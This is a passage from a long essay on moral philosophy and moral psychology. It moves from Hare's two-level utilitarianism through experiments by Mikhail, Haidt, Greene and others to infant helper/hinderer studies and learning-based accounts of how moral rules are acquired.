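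Hare's critics, Bernard Williams among them, doubted that one person can hold both attitudes. A man with a good upbringing finds treachery hateful in itself, rather than thinking of it as something a useful rule forbids, and the rule works so well because of that hatred. When he moves to the critical level, he has to regard his hatred as a device for producing good results and be ready to discard it if another would work better. Mill had blamed the habit of analysis for wearing away the feelings his father had taught him, but Hare asks people to analyse their moral feelings without losing them.

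People do manage something like it. A surgeon may feel disgusted with herself for skipping part of her scrubbing routine and also know why her teachers drilled it into her. But her disgust and her knowledge are both about infection. If she learned that one step did nothing, she would expect her disgust at skipping it to fade, and she wouldn't miss it. By contrast, someone who works out that betraying a dead friend would do no harm is supposed to go on feeling that it would be vile, while believing at the critical level that, in this case, it wouldn't be wrong.

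Hare could say that we should calculate only in calm moments and rely on our principles when we have to act. This helps with sudden temptations, but the man holding the deposit may have years to think, and he has to decide whether his situation is unusual enough to calculate about. If he calculates to decide that, he has already left the intuitive level, but if he follows a rule against calculating, he may keep to it even when he could know that breaking it would be better. Sidgwick had been willing to let a few enlightened people calculate while everyone else followed the rules, an arrangement that Williams called "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. Hare's view was more democratic, but it required the same person to calculate and to follow the rules.

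### Which part has the last word

| | What is innate | What people work out | What prevails in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spencer | Moral feelings inherited from ancestors' pleasures and pains | Laws of conduct, from the conditions of life | The deduced laws |
| Darwin | Social instincts, including sympathy | Which customs help the community, and how far sympathy should extend | The good of the community, though he mostly describes the conflict |
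| Sidgwick | No particular moral feeling; reason grasps the axioms | Nearly all specific duties | Benevolence, with self-interest as an undefeated rival |
| Ross | No particular moral feeling; a mature mind sees the basic duties | How much good each act would do | A judgement about which duty is weightier |
| Hare | No particular moral feeling; upbringing supplies the intuitions | Which intuitions to teach, and what to do when they clash | Calculation |

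Innateness matters a great deal to Spencer and Darwin but hardly at all to the other three. Evidence about babies or distant societies could refute Darwin's history of conscience, but it wouldn't affect Ross's or Hare's theories, which don't depend on where people's moral feelings came from.

Ross and Hare disagree about how to treat a moral conviction that persists even when following it would not do the most good. Suppose that keeping the deposit would do very slightly more good than handing it over, and that nobody will ever know. Nearly everyone still feels that the holder should hand it over. Ross counts that feeling as knowledge and rejects any theory that conflicts with it, while Hare attributes it to a good education and thinks we should be glad to have it but should not use it as evidence. Each can explain why the other finds his own view obvious, so another example of the same kind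 won't settle the matter. One of them would have to show, without relying on the disputed conviction, whether people's feelings about such cases are reliable.

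## Experiments on adult judgement, 2001–2026

Psychologists have put cases like Ross's and Hare's to large numbers of people, changing one detail at a time to see how answers change. Many of these experiments use sacrificial dilemmas, imagined cases in which someone can save several people only by harming or killing another. In the best-known dilemma, the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Someone can save them by pushing a man into its path, or by throwing a switch that sends it towards one man instead. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says researchers sometimes use the problem to test whether people are consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, or deontologists, who think some kinds of act are wrong even when they do more good.

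### A grammar of morals

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls compared people's sense of justice with their knowledge of grammar, a comparison he borrowed from the linguist Noam Chomsky. English speakers hear at once that "a red big ball" is wrong, though few could state the rule about the order of adjectives. Similarly, to describe people's sense of justice, a philosopher has to find the principles that would produce their considered judgements, which may not be the principles they quote. John Mikhail, an American legal scholar, turned the comparison into a psychological theory in *Universal moral grammar* (2007) and the book *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011).

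Phelan's review of *Elements of Moral Cognition* sets out Mikhail's main argument. People can judge any number of acts they have never come across. Their minds are finite, so they must have a finite set of rules that generates the judgements, just as speakers must have a grammar. This is a good argument for rules of some sort, but it doesn't show what the rules are about, since "Do whatever produces the most happiness" is also a finite rule that covers every case.

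In Mikhail's theory, people go through several steps without noticing. They put the events in order, work out what caused what, and mark the effects as good or bad. Then they infer what the agent intended, assuming good intentions unless something suggests otherwise. They classify the harmful events as battery (harmful contact without consent) or homicide, and decide whether each was an end, a means or a side effect. They apply the moral rules last.

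Those rules forbid intentional battery and homicide, and tell people to rescue others. Another rule, the principle of double effect, allows an otherwise forbidden act if the agent does not directly intend the forbidden part, aims only at the good effects, does more good than harm, and has no morally better alternative. Mikhail and other researchers tested the theory by asking people whether acts like these were permissible:

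| Agent | How he saves five people from a train | Harm to the one man | Share who said it was permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ian | Pushes a large man off a footbridge into its path | Means | 10% |
| Victor | Throws a switch that drops a large man off a footbridge | Means | 37% |
| Ned | Diverts it onto a loop of track, where a heavy man's body slows it | Means | 48% |
| Oscar | Diverts it onto a loop, where it kills a man and then hits a heavy object that slows it | Side effect | 62% |
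| Hank | Diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it kills a man | Side effect | A large majority |

In each case the agent sacrifices one man to save five, so anyone who only counted lives would give the same answer every time. People's answers differ, so they plainly respond to something besides the numbers. They also answer quickly and confidently, and the principles they give when asked to justify their answers don't fit the pattern of those answers.

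The figures fit double effect less well than they seem to. Phelan objects that Mikhail treats the more popular answer in each case as the one the grammar produces. For Ned, this means treating a 52 to 48 split as a settled verdict. Speakers of a language rarely split so evenly over whether a sentence is grammatical. The answers about Ned are also much closer to those about Oscar than to those about Ian, though the theory groups Ned with Ian.

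The doctrine of double effect forbids what both Ian and Victor do, so it doesn't explain why more than three times as many people excuse Victor as excuse Ian. Mikhail counts three batteries in Ian's act (touching the man, throwing him off, and making the train hit him) but only two in Victor's. As Phelan points out, this explains the difference only if people think of Ian's touch as a separate injury that he knowingly inflicts, and probably few do.

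If Mikhail is roughly right, adults have moral rules, which Hutcheson's moral sense did not contain. Locke had argued that if a moral rule were innate, everyone would accept it, but he assumed that people know which rules they accept. Someone may follow the doctrine of double effect all her life and still reject it when a philosopher states it. So Locke's evidence about what nations profess doesn't refute a theory of unconscious rules.

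Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008), in *Reviving Rawls's linguistic analogy*, used a very large web survey and data from brain-damaged patients to argue that some moral judgements are universal and rest on principles people cannot consciously inspect. They inferred that nobody could have learned these principles from explicit teaching. That seems right, since parents can't teach a rule they can't state. But children learn a good deal that nobody explains to them, so it doesn't follow that the principles are innate. A boy who is scolded for pushing his sister, but only mildly corrected for knocking her over by accident, has learned something about intention. Mikhail's book hardly discusses how people acquire the grammar.

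His supporters also doubt that feeling produces moral judgement. They argue, as Cushman, Young and Greene (2010) report in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, that a person must first work out who did what, and with what intention. This is a fair objection to the view that moral feeling needs no thought, but Hutcheson and Hume had already accepted that such thought comes first. Hume and Reid disagreed about whether approval is itself a feeling or a judgement, and that question remains open.

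### Julie and Mark

The American psychologist Jonathan Haidt used a different sort of case, in which people condemn an act that apparently hurts nobody. In the story, a brother and sister, Mark and Julie, are on holiday together and decide to have sex once. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) reported that most people say at once that this was wrong and then look for a reason. They mention inbreeding, then remember the contraception, or predict emotional harm although the story rules it out. Many end by saying, "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong." Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding. In their interviews, the share of people who said the siblings had done nothing wrong rose only from 20% at the start to 32% after all the arguments.

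Haidt concluded that a quick intuition normally causes a moral judgement, and that reasoning comes afterwards. He compared a person defending her judgement to a lawyer building a case rather than a judge looking for the truth. He thought people could reason their way to a judgement in private, but rarely did. He argued that reasoning influences judgements mainly when one person's arguments trigger new intuitions in another.

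Haidt also challenged a popular explanation of moral disagreement. Researchers had found that people who condemn abortion tend to believe that life begins at conception, and inferred that the belief produces the judgement. Haidt replied that the judgement might equally produce the belief. The same objection applies to Hutcheson's view that nations disagree about right and wrong because they hold different beliefs about what does good. In an earlier study of Americans and Brazilians, Haidt and two colleagues described acts such as eating one's dead pet dog or cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most people agreed that nobody was hurt but still called the acts wrong. Their answers about whether watching the act would bother them predicted their verdicts better than their answers about whether it did harm.

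The story of Julie and Mark is weaker evidence than it looks, because people may not believe it. In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) asked 24 students to rate parts of the story from 0 (not believable at all) to 100. The average rating was 83 for the claim that the siblings would keep their secret, but only 25 for the claim that sex would not damage their relationship, and 20 for the claim that it would have no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them.

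Royzman and colleagues then interviewed 28 other students much as Haidt had. Twenty-one disapproved of the siblings, and none of those who heard the counterargument changed their minds. Fifteen of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, so they were dumbfounded by Haidt's standard. Yet all 21 expected the act to have bad consequences. The interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, and all 17 agreed that they should not have withdrawn their reasons. Most said they had felt pressed to, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if there were no harm. In a last study of 53 students, the estimated rate of dumbfounding was about zero after accounting for whether they believed the story and whether they thought only harmful acts could be wrong.

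People may also condemn the siblings for taking a risk, as they condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely. In *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019) gave 238 Americans a version about first cousins. The more likely people thought it was that the act could have caused harm, the more wrong they judged it, with a correlation of 0.64 (1 would be a perfect match). In a further experiment, drawing attention to harms that might have happened made people's judgements harsher, which is evidence that thinking about consequences affects the verdict. But when Stanley and colleagues also measured disgust, it predicted condemnation of the cousins better than perceived risk did, with a correlation of 0.80 compared with 0.61. Haidt could reply that disgust makes people think an act is risky, and correlations can't rule that out.

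The online course notes *Moral Dumbfounding* cite a study in which Haidt and a colleague gave people a second mental task during the interview. The task made them more dumbfounded but did not change their judgements or make them easier to persuade. The result fits the idea that finding reasons is separate from reaching a verdict, but it also fits the idea that people have trouble putting their reasons into words while doing another task.

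Haidt's critics have shown that very few people condemn an act while sincerely believing they have no reason to. Their work also gives grounds to distrust what people say in such interviews, since Royzman's students gave up reasons they still believed in. Hutcheson treated the reasons people offer in moral arguments as evidence that they all approve of benevolence. That evidence is weaker than he thought if people choose their reasons to suit the listener.

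None of this shows whether horror of incest is innate. A quick reaction may come from instinct or, as Paley suggested, from hearing "how wicked!" said in a disapproving tone in early childhood. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science*, most psychologists now accept that many moral judgements arise quickly, but that people can also reason their way to new ones when a situation is unfamiliar or someone gives them a good argument.

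### Greene's two processes

Joshua Greene, an American philosopher and psychologist, proposed that a fast emotional process and a slower reasoning process compete to shape moral judgements. When someone imagines pushing a man off a footbridge to save five others, the fast process produces alarm, which inclines them to judge the act wrong. The slower process, which uses attention and working memory, compares the number of lives lost and saved, which inclines them to approve. Throwing a switch causes much less alarm, so in that case people usually judge by the number of lives.

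Greene's first evidence came from a brain-scan study by Greene, Sommerville and colleagues (2001), *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*. In two experiments, each with nine people, participants considered 60 dilemmas, some about "personal" harm such as pushing someone and some about less direct harm. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain areas associated with emotion and less in areas associated with working memory. People who approved of a personal harm also seemed to take longer to answer, as if they had to overcome a first reaction.

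The samples were tiny, and each of these brain areas has many functions, so activity there is rather weak evidence of what a person is feeling. The finding about answering times did not last, because McGuire and colleagues (2009) reanalysed the data and found that it depended on a few dilemmas in which nearly everyone quickly rejected a pointless killing.

People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain, provided stronger evidence. These patients can reason normally but feel little guilt or sympathy. In 2007 Koenigs, Young and colleagues compared six of them with twelve healthy people and twelve who had damage elsewhere in the brain. In hard cases, such as smothering a crying baby so that soldiers don't find and kill everyone in hiding, the six were more willing to do the harm. In easier cases they judged like everyone else.

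So emotion does seem to contribute to the normal refusal, although the study had only six patients. The result also fits the view that people have a moral sense. Hume said that only disease or madness could remove moral feeling, and he would have expected people who had lost some of it to judge differently. Their answers don't show that normal moral feeling is mistaken, just as a colour-blind man's answers don't show that grass has no colour. Nor does the result show whether moral feelings are innate, because the patients were adults when the damage occurred and could have learned those feelings earlier.

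Greene's theory also predicts that distraction will interfere with counting lives but not with alarm. In 2008 he and his colleagues asked 82 students to judge dilemmas while watching for a particular digit in a stream of numbers. The extra task slowed judgements in favour of sacrifice by roughly three-quarters of a second, but not judgements against it. The students still approved of sacrifice about as often as they did without the task, so the distraction delayed their counting without preventing it.

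Time pressure has had mixed effects on whether people approve of sacrificing some lives to save others. The course notes *A Dual Process Theory of Ethical Judgement* describe a 2014 experiment by Trémolière and Bonnefon, who varied how many people a sacrifice would save. When it would save only a few lives for each one lost, people under time pressure approved less often than people with plenty of time. When it would save the most lives, both groups approved equally often. Hurried people can apparently still take a very large difference in the number of deaths into account.

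Larger studies have given the theory less support. Tinghög and colleagues (2016) gave four trolley-type dilemmas to over 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States, and found no evidence that time pressure or a distracting task changed their judgements. Bago and De Neys (2019) had people answer under a deadline while remembering something else, then answer again without either constraint. Most of those who finally chose to sacrifice one person to save others had also chosen it the first time, so they could not have been correcting an initial instinct against it.

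*A Dual Process Theory of Ethical Judgement* suggests keeping only the claim that at least two processes, one less demanding than the other, contribute to moral judgement and can conflict. Emotion may play a part in both. Hume would have insisted that it does, since comparing five deaths with one moves only someone who already cares whether people die. Fiery Cushman, a psychologist at Harvard, instead distinguishes a learned dislike of certain actions from a preference for certain outcomes.

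### Who is willing to sacrifice one for five?

Psychologists often call the choice to push the man "utilitarian". A utilitarian would push him out of equal concern for all six people, but someone who doesn't much mind killing may make the same choice. Bartels and Pizarro (2011), in *The mismeasure of morals*, gave 208 students dilemmas and personality tests. The students most willing to sacrifice people scored higher on measures of psychopathy and cynical manipulation, and were more inclined to think life meaningless. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) found that willingness to sacrifice was not associated with other signs of impartial concern, such as giving to distant strangers or treating one's own interests as no more important than other people's.

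The psychologist Bertram Gawronski and his colleagues argue that we can't call a judgement consequentialist until we check that it changes when the consequences do. In 2013, he and Paul Conway found a way to check this, called process dissociation, which compares two sorts of dilemma. In a conflict case, a harmful act does more good than harm, as when torturing a man would reveal a bomb about to kill many people. In an aligned case, the act does more harm than good, as when torturing him would only prevent minor damage. Someone who cares about outcomes will accept the act only in the conflict case, while someone who hates doing harm will refuse in both.

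Let *U* be the chance that concern for outcomes decides a person's answer. When it doesn't, let *D* be the chance that aversion to harm decides it. In a conflict case only aversion leads to refusal, so

P(refuse in conflict case) = (1 − *U*) × *D*.

In an aligned case concern for outcomes leads to refusal too, so

P(refuse in aligned case) = *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*.

Subtracting the first line from the second gives *U*, and dividing the conflict figure by (1 − *U*) gives *D*.

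Suppose Anna and Ben both refuse in 40% of conflict cases. They would get the same utilitarian score in an ordinary trolley study. But Anna refuses in 90% of aligned cases and Ben in only 50%. Anna's *U* is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and her *D* is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Ben's *U* is 0.1, and his *D* is 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44. Anna cares much more than Ben both about outcomes and about not doing harm, but these two concerns often conflict for her.

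Using this method, Conway and Gawronski found that *D* was higher in people with more sympathy for others, and that a distracting task lowered *U* but not *D*. This supports Greene better than his own distraction experiment did. In a later study, which Greene co-authored, people with psychopathic traits had a much lower *D* and a slightly lower *U*, so they resemble Ben. Some people would push the man because they care about the five, and others because they don't much care about him.

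In Conway and Gawronski's equations, aversion to harm affects a judgement only when concern for outcomes has not already determined it. This order is a mathematical convenience, and the mind might well work the other way round. Refusing to cause harm in their dilemmas also usually meant doing nothing. In 2017 Gawronski and his colleagues separated the two by adding cases in which the agent has to act to prevent a harm. Distraction in these experiments seemed mainly to make people more reluctant to act at all. If so, some of the apparent evidence for a quick moral reaction against harm may instead reflect a general reluctance to act when distracted.

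Even a high *U* shows only that someone weighs the lives in the story. *Beyond sacrificial harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2018) therefore divided utilitarian attitudes into instrumental harm and impartial beneficence. Instrumental harm is a willingness to hurt some people to help more. Impartial beneficence is the belief that we should do as much for distant strangers as for those close to us, even when this requires great personal sacrifice. In the general public the two are only weakly related. People with more sympathy tend to score higher on impartial beneficence and lower on instrumental harm.

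Trolley problems measure only the willingness to harm, not the concern for everybody on which Hutcheson and Mill built their theories. The available evidence suggests that hardly anyone starts with such concern. *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism* reports that people favour their own group, feel more obliged to rescue a child drowning in front of them than one in a distant poor country, and sympathise more with people alive now than with future generations. Hume's view in the *Treatise*, that nobody naturally loves mankind as such, has held up better than Hutcheson's hope that everyone does.

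### What if everyone did that?

Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, tested whether people judge an act by asking what would happen if everybody did it. A bystander may object in this way when someone walks across new grass. One person does no damage, and there may be no rule against it, so neither the consequences of the act nor a rule explains the objection.

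Participants in one experiment considered a lake where a new kind of hook catches far more fish than the old one. The fish would survive if a few people used it but die out if many did. One man wants to use the new hook. In one version of the story hardly anyone else wants to, and in another many people do. His use of the hook would do no harm by itself in either version, yet participants were much more willing to permit it when few others wanted to use it. Children showed a similar pattern.

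Kant and Mill would both have taken this result as support for their views. People in the experiment ask Kant's question, but they seem to object because the fish would disappear, which fits Mill's reading of Kant. The method also gives an answer about the secret deposit that ordinary calculation of consequences does not, because secrecy makes no difference to what would happen if everyone kept such money.

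Universalization can't fully explain why people think betrayal is wrong. It allows the man at the lake to use his hook because so few others want one. The same reasoning would seem to let someone holding a dead friend's money keep it if hardly anyone else were tempted to do the same, but few people would accept that.

In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues (2024) offered a theory to connect these ways of thinking. They suggest that moral judgement aims at what everyone affected would agree to if they could bargain fairly. Real bargaining takes time, and often the people concerned are absent or too numerous, so someone making a judgement uses an easier method. They may follow a rule that usually gives the result people would accept, ask what would happen if everyone did the same, add up the good and bad consequences, or imagine the bargain. In related experiments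 on when people may break a rule, participants' answers depended partly on whether the person affected would probably have consented.

This theory explains Butler's example of the stolen cloth rather well. The weaver might sell the cloth, but he would not agree to let a stranger take it merely because someone else would enjoy it more. An agreement has to offer something to each person, whereas a utilitarian adds up everyone's gains and losses. But the theory allows so many shortcuts that it could accommodate almost any judgement after the fact. To test it, researchers have to predict which shortcut people will use, based on the time they have and the size of the stakes. Even if people normally choose the shortcut that suits the problem, that won't show whether they were born with this ability or learned it from experience.

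Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, also treat moral theories as ways of coping with limited time and information, though they report no new experiment. They distinguish breadth (how many people and relations someone takes into account) from depth (how far ahead that person traces the effects). Nobody can have unlimited breadth and depth. A mother may think very carefully about one child, while a finance minister needs simple rules for millions of taxpayers. Two people with the same values may therefore disagree because one has considered more people and the other has looked further ahead.

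Kanwal and colleagues say they are not arguing for any particular ethical theory. Yet they measure every strategy by how far it falls short of an ideal sum of welfare over time, in which later welfare counts for less. Rules then look like shortcuts because this definition makes outcomes what matters. Ross would say that the duty to keep a promise is not a shortcut to good outcomes, and Sidgwick would ask why next year's happiness should count for less than this year's.

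### Does explaining a judgement discredit it?

Greene and Peter Singer think these experiments support utilitarianism. In one argument, Greene notes that people object more to killing a man by pushing him than by throwing a switch, but he claims that the use of physical force can't matter morally. If a friend telephoned from the footbridge to ask whether he should sacrifice the man, Greene argues, you would not ask whether he meant to use his hands. Greene concludes that people's reaction to the footbridge case depends partly on something irrelevant, so they should trust it less.

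The philosopher Selim Berker replied in 2009 that the neuroscience contributes nothing to this sort of argument, because the premise that discredits the reaction is that force doesn't matter morally, and that premise doesn't come from brain scans. He was right about the scans, but an experiment may still be needed to show that force affects people's judgements, since few people would have guessed that it does.

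In Mikhail's figures, 10% of people approve of what Ian does when he pushes, and 37% approve of what Victor does when he throws a switch. If force is irrelevant, some of those who condemn Ian are reacting to the wrong thing. But 63% still don't accept what Victor does, even though he never touches anyone. To discredit their view, Greene would have to show that using a man as a means is also irrelevant, which Ross and other opponents of Mill deny.

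Some judgements fail a consistency test that requires almost no moral theory. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people chose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. When the certain option was described as "200 people will be saved", they preferred it by three to one to a gamble with the same average result. When the same option was that 400 people would die, about three to one preferred the gamble. A change of wording can't make a policy better, so at least one set of answers is mistaken, though the experiment doesn't show which. The participants were judging outcomes, so people who reason about consequences also need to check their intuitions.

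The encyclopedia also cites experiments in which people judged more harshly when sitting at a dirty table or after a bitter drink. These are weaker evidence that moral judgement is unreliable. Landy and Goodwin (2015) combined many studies of disgust unrelated to what was being judged and found a very small effect, which might disappear after accounting for unpublished studies that found none.

Greene has another argument, which doesn't depend on agreement about force. He says quick reactions work well when evolution, culture or a person's own experience has shaped them on similar problems. It would be a miracle if they also worked on unfamiliar problems, so people should reason about those instead. This is close to Hare's view and is sensible advice about climate policy, but it helps less with the secret deposit. People have always trusted and betrayed their friends, so Greene's principle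 seems to support trusting the feeling that the holder must hand over the money. Greene could answer that the feeling developed because betrayal usually does harm, and that a harmless betrayal is a new problem. But he would then be assuming that betrayal is wrong only because of the harm, which is what Ross and Hare disagreed about.

In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), Singer argued that we inherited a horror of killing by hand because people could kill only at close quarters for most of human history. He argued that we have no such horror of killing with a switch because switches are too recent. He thought this explanation left no reason to trust the horror, whereas the judgement that five deaths are worse than one seemed to him more like a product of reason.

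A judgement's evolutionary history discredits it only if evolution would have produced the judgement whether or not it was true. Natural selection presumably also gave parents their horror at their children's pain, and nobody thinks this makes children's pain unimportant. The concern that makes five deaths seem worse than one probably evolved too. Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek later argued that Sidgwick's principle of benevolence avoids this problem, because selection favours creatures that look after themselves and their relatives, and so would be unlikely to have produced the belief that a stranger's good matters as much as one's own.

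People's partiality fits that argument. But a belief that evolution doesn't explain may still come from upbringing, as Mill's did, and upbringing can teach mistakes. Singer and de Lazari-Radek therefore need Sidgwick's claim that a careful thinker can see that the principle is true. The trolley experiments can't support that claim, because willingness to push a man off a bridge has little to do with caring about strangers.

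## Infants and moral learning, 2007–2026

Adults have had decades to learn moral responses, so experiments on them can't easily separate innate responses from learned ones. Hutcheson's example of children who side with the kind characters in stories has the same weakness. In 2007 three American psychologists found a way to tell a story to babies who couldn't yet talk.

### The climber on the hill

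In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies aged six and ten months a puppet show whose characters were wooden shapes with eyes. One character, the climber, tried twice to get up a hill and slid back each time. On its next attempt, either a helper pushed it up from below or a hinderer pushed it down from above. After the babies had watched both endings several times, an experimenter offered them the helper and the hinderer. Fourteen of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. If the babies had chosen at random, the chance of at least 26 of the 28 picking the helper would have been about 1 in 660,000.

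To check whether the babies simply liked anything that pushes upwards, the psychologists showed other babies the same pushes with a climber that had no eyes and never moved by itself. These babies showed no preference. In a further experiment, babies preferred a helper to a neutral shape that had taken no part, and preferred the neutral shape to a hinderer.

Goldman, a science journalist, quotes the psychologists' argument that each baby was judging as an "unaffected, unrelated (and therefore unbiased) third party". Hutcheson had argued similarly from our admiration for patriots in distant countries. But the babies were also choosing which character to take hold of. Because babies depend on other people for everything, they have good reason to prefer a helpful character, and this preference could be an early form of prudence.

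In *Is morality a gadget?* (2019), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes complains that it took five years for anyone to notice a flaw in the puppet show. The climber bounced up and down when it reached the top, so babies may have preferred the helper because they liked the bouncing. Damian Scarf and his colleagues made the climber bounce at the bottom instead, and babies then preferred the hinderer. Hamlin and her colleagues replied that the eyes of Scarf's climber rolled about, so babies may not have understood that it was trying to reach the top. Hamlin later reported that babies preferred the helper when the climber's eyes were fixed on the top, but not when its eyes moved freely.

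### Thirty-seven laboratories

By 2018, according to a count that Heyes cites, only 37% of other researchers' experiments had found a preference for the helper. Hamlin then took part in a much larger test by ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories that run the same experiment together. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 babies aged between five and a half and ten and a half months, and 567 of them completed the procedure well enough to count. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports that about 49% chose the helper. In a comparison condition, where the characters pushed a lifeless object, 56% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

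The researchers concluded that the preference is weaker than earlier studies suggested, appears later, or doesn't exist. Defenders of the original finding point out that the babies in the large study watched an animated film, because 37 laboratories could not have given identical puppet shows. Babies may be less interested in characters on a screen, or may not connect them with the objects an experimenter holds out afterwards. Defenders can also cite studies that used other stories, such as one in which a puppet struggles to open a box. Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian combined the earlier research in 2018 and found that about two in three babies had chosen the kinder character.

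The hill experiment is now poor evidence for an innate moral sense. The film may well have made a difference, and a large study with live puppets could test this. But the earlier studies were mostly small, and researchers are less likely to publish a small study that finds nothing, so the two-in-three figure is probably too high.

The lack of a reliable preference at six months isn't evidence against an innate moral sense, since an innate capacity may appear late. A reliable preference wouldn't have proved innateness either, because babies could have learned it from six months with people who pick them up when they cry. Heyes thinks psychologists are too quick to treat whatever appears early as inborn, given how fast babies learn.

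### The poverty of the stimulus

Mikhail and others who believe in an innate moral grammar have an argument that doesn't depend on babies' choices. It is called the poverty of the stimulus, and they took it from Chomsky's work on language. Applied to morality, it goes roughly like this:

1. Young children apply moral distinctions, such as the one between hurting someone on purpose and hurting them by accident, to cases they have never met before.
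2. The scoldings and examples they have met fit many different rules, and adults rarely state the right one.
3. Nobody could find the right rule from such evidence by general methods of learning.
4. So children must start with some specifically moral knowledge that excludes the wrong rules.

Few people dispute the first premise, that there is a large gap between the small number of unreliable observations a child makes and the general principles she ends up with. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) accept it in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*.

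The second premise probably underestimates how much evidence children have. The psychologist Judith Smetana watched mothers with toddlers and found that when a child hit someone, the mother tended to point out that it hurt, but when he broke a rule of manners, she was more likely just to tell him to stop. Heyes adds that adults "leak" their morality without meaning to teach. A boy can learn something about fraud from his mother's expression when a neighbour mentions a swindler, even if she never talks about it.

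Heyes calls this learning *from* other people, because the boy acquires an attitude that his mother already has. He learns *about* other people when he finds out for himself that his sister won't play with him after he hits her. The difference affects whether he should trust what he learns. Children in West Africa learn from adults how to remove the poison from cassava, a method they could never safely discover by trial and error. Moral attitudes may also preserve hard-won knowledge, but copying preserves mistakes too.

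In *Is Morality Innate?*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz objects to treating whatever children start with as moral. He calls a trait innate only if people acquire it through psychological mechanisms dedicated to that trait. Starlings learn their songs with an ability that evolved for learning songs, while a pigeon that learns to play a toy piano for food uses a general ability to repeat whatever brings rewards. Prinz thinks people acquire morality more in the way the pigeon learns the piano. Children need to tell accidents from deliberate acts to predict what people will do, whether or not anyone deserves blame. They may find a scream distressing because screams signal danger. Prinz points out that chinchillas can sort human speech sounds into categories, so even an inborn ability that language depends on need not have evolved for language.

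If Prinz is right, there is no moral faculty in his sense, but much of Hutcheson's view could still be true. Hutcheson claimed that people naturally come to approve of kindness, and several general abilities might together produce that approval in nearly every child. Prinz himself thinks people are naturally fond of company and care about their friends.

Heyes doubts that even sympathy is inborn. Newborns cry when they hear crying, perhaps from an instinct to share distress, but she infers that they learn to do so because they so often hear their own cries while they are upset. Her evidence is that they cry more at a recording of themselves than at one of another newborn, and more at a newborn than at a six-month-old. She also cites an experiment in which adults playing a game saw someone grimace while they themselves were smiling, or smile while they were grimacing. After only 16 such experiences,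 their faces tended to react to other people's expressions in the opposite way from normal. This suggests that sympathy is easier to change than Hume supposed, though it doesn't prove that sympathy is learned, since experience can also redirect an instinct.

### Does the rule forbid an act or an outcome?

Shaun Nichols, an American philosopher, disputes the third premise by showing how a general method of learning can find the right rule. Suppose a girl starts at a nursery and sees the staff scold three children for treading mud into the carpet. The rule might forbid children to bring mud in, or it might forbid them to leave mud on the carpet, whoever brought it in, so that a child who walked past someone else's mud would also break it.

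All three scoldings fit both rules. But if the broader rule were in force, she would expect to see some scoldings for walking past mud. Say that half of all offences against the broader rule are of that kind. The chance that three offences picked at random would all involve bringing mud in is then

½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛.

Under the narrower rule the chance is 1. If she began by thinking the two rules equally likely, the probability of the narrower rule is now

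1 / (1 + ⅛) = 8/9, or about 89%.

A single scolding for walking past someone else's mud would show that the narrower rule was wrong. Nobody has to state the rule, and the same method works just as well for learning word meanings.

In 2016 Nichols and his colleagues found that adults drew this kind of inference when they learned invented rules from examples. When every example showed someone deliberately bringing about a result, people concluded that the rule didn't forbid allowing it. They often needed only one example, fewer than the calculation would justify, so they seemed to expect rules to be about acts. A nativist could say that this expectation is innate. In 2017 Alisabeth Ayars and Nichols tested another explanation, that people expect this because most of the rules they have met are about acts. Participants who were first taught three rules that forbade allowing a result were more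 likely to interpret the next rule in the same way.

This is a good reply to the claim that learning couldn't produce such rules. It might explain why adults judge the man who pushes someone off a footbridge more harshly than one who lets people die. But the participants were adults, who already had the ideas of doing and allowing. The girl at the nursery can't compare the two rules unless both have occurred to her, and a nativist can still ask how she came to think of them. Nichols's best answer is that children also need the distinction between doing and allowing to understand events that have nothing to do with morality.

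### How consequences can teach a rule

Even if children learn rules about acts, that doesn't explain why breaking one feels bad. Cushman's explanation, which he set out in 2013, relies on a distinction from the study of reward. One way to value an action is to predict what it will lead to and ask how good that would be. This is model-based learning, because it requires a mental model of how actions produce results. The other way, model-free learning, stores a value for the action itself and adjusts it after each experience:

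new value = old value + *a* × (result − old value).

Here *a* is the learning rate, which determines how much one experience counts. Suppose it is ½, and a small boy starts with no feelings about hitting. He hits his sister, she screams, and his father shouts at him, which is worth −10 to him. The stored value of hitting falls from 0 to −5. If the same thing happens twice more, the value falls to −7.5 and then −8.75.

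Now his uncle puts on thick padding and invites the boy to hit him as hard as he can. If the boy predicts the result, he will expect no harm. But the stored value of hitting is still −8.75, so he hangs back. Hitting feels wrong to him, though he isn't thinking about his sister's screams and may not even remember them. If he does hit his uncle and nothing bad happens, the value rises to about −4.4, and each further harmless blow brings it closer to zero.

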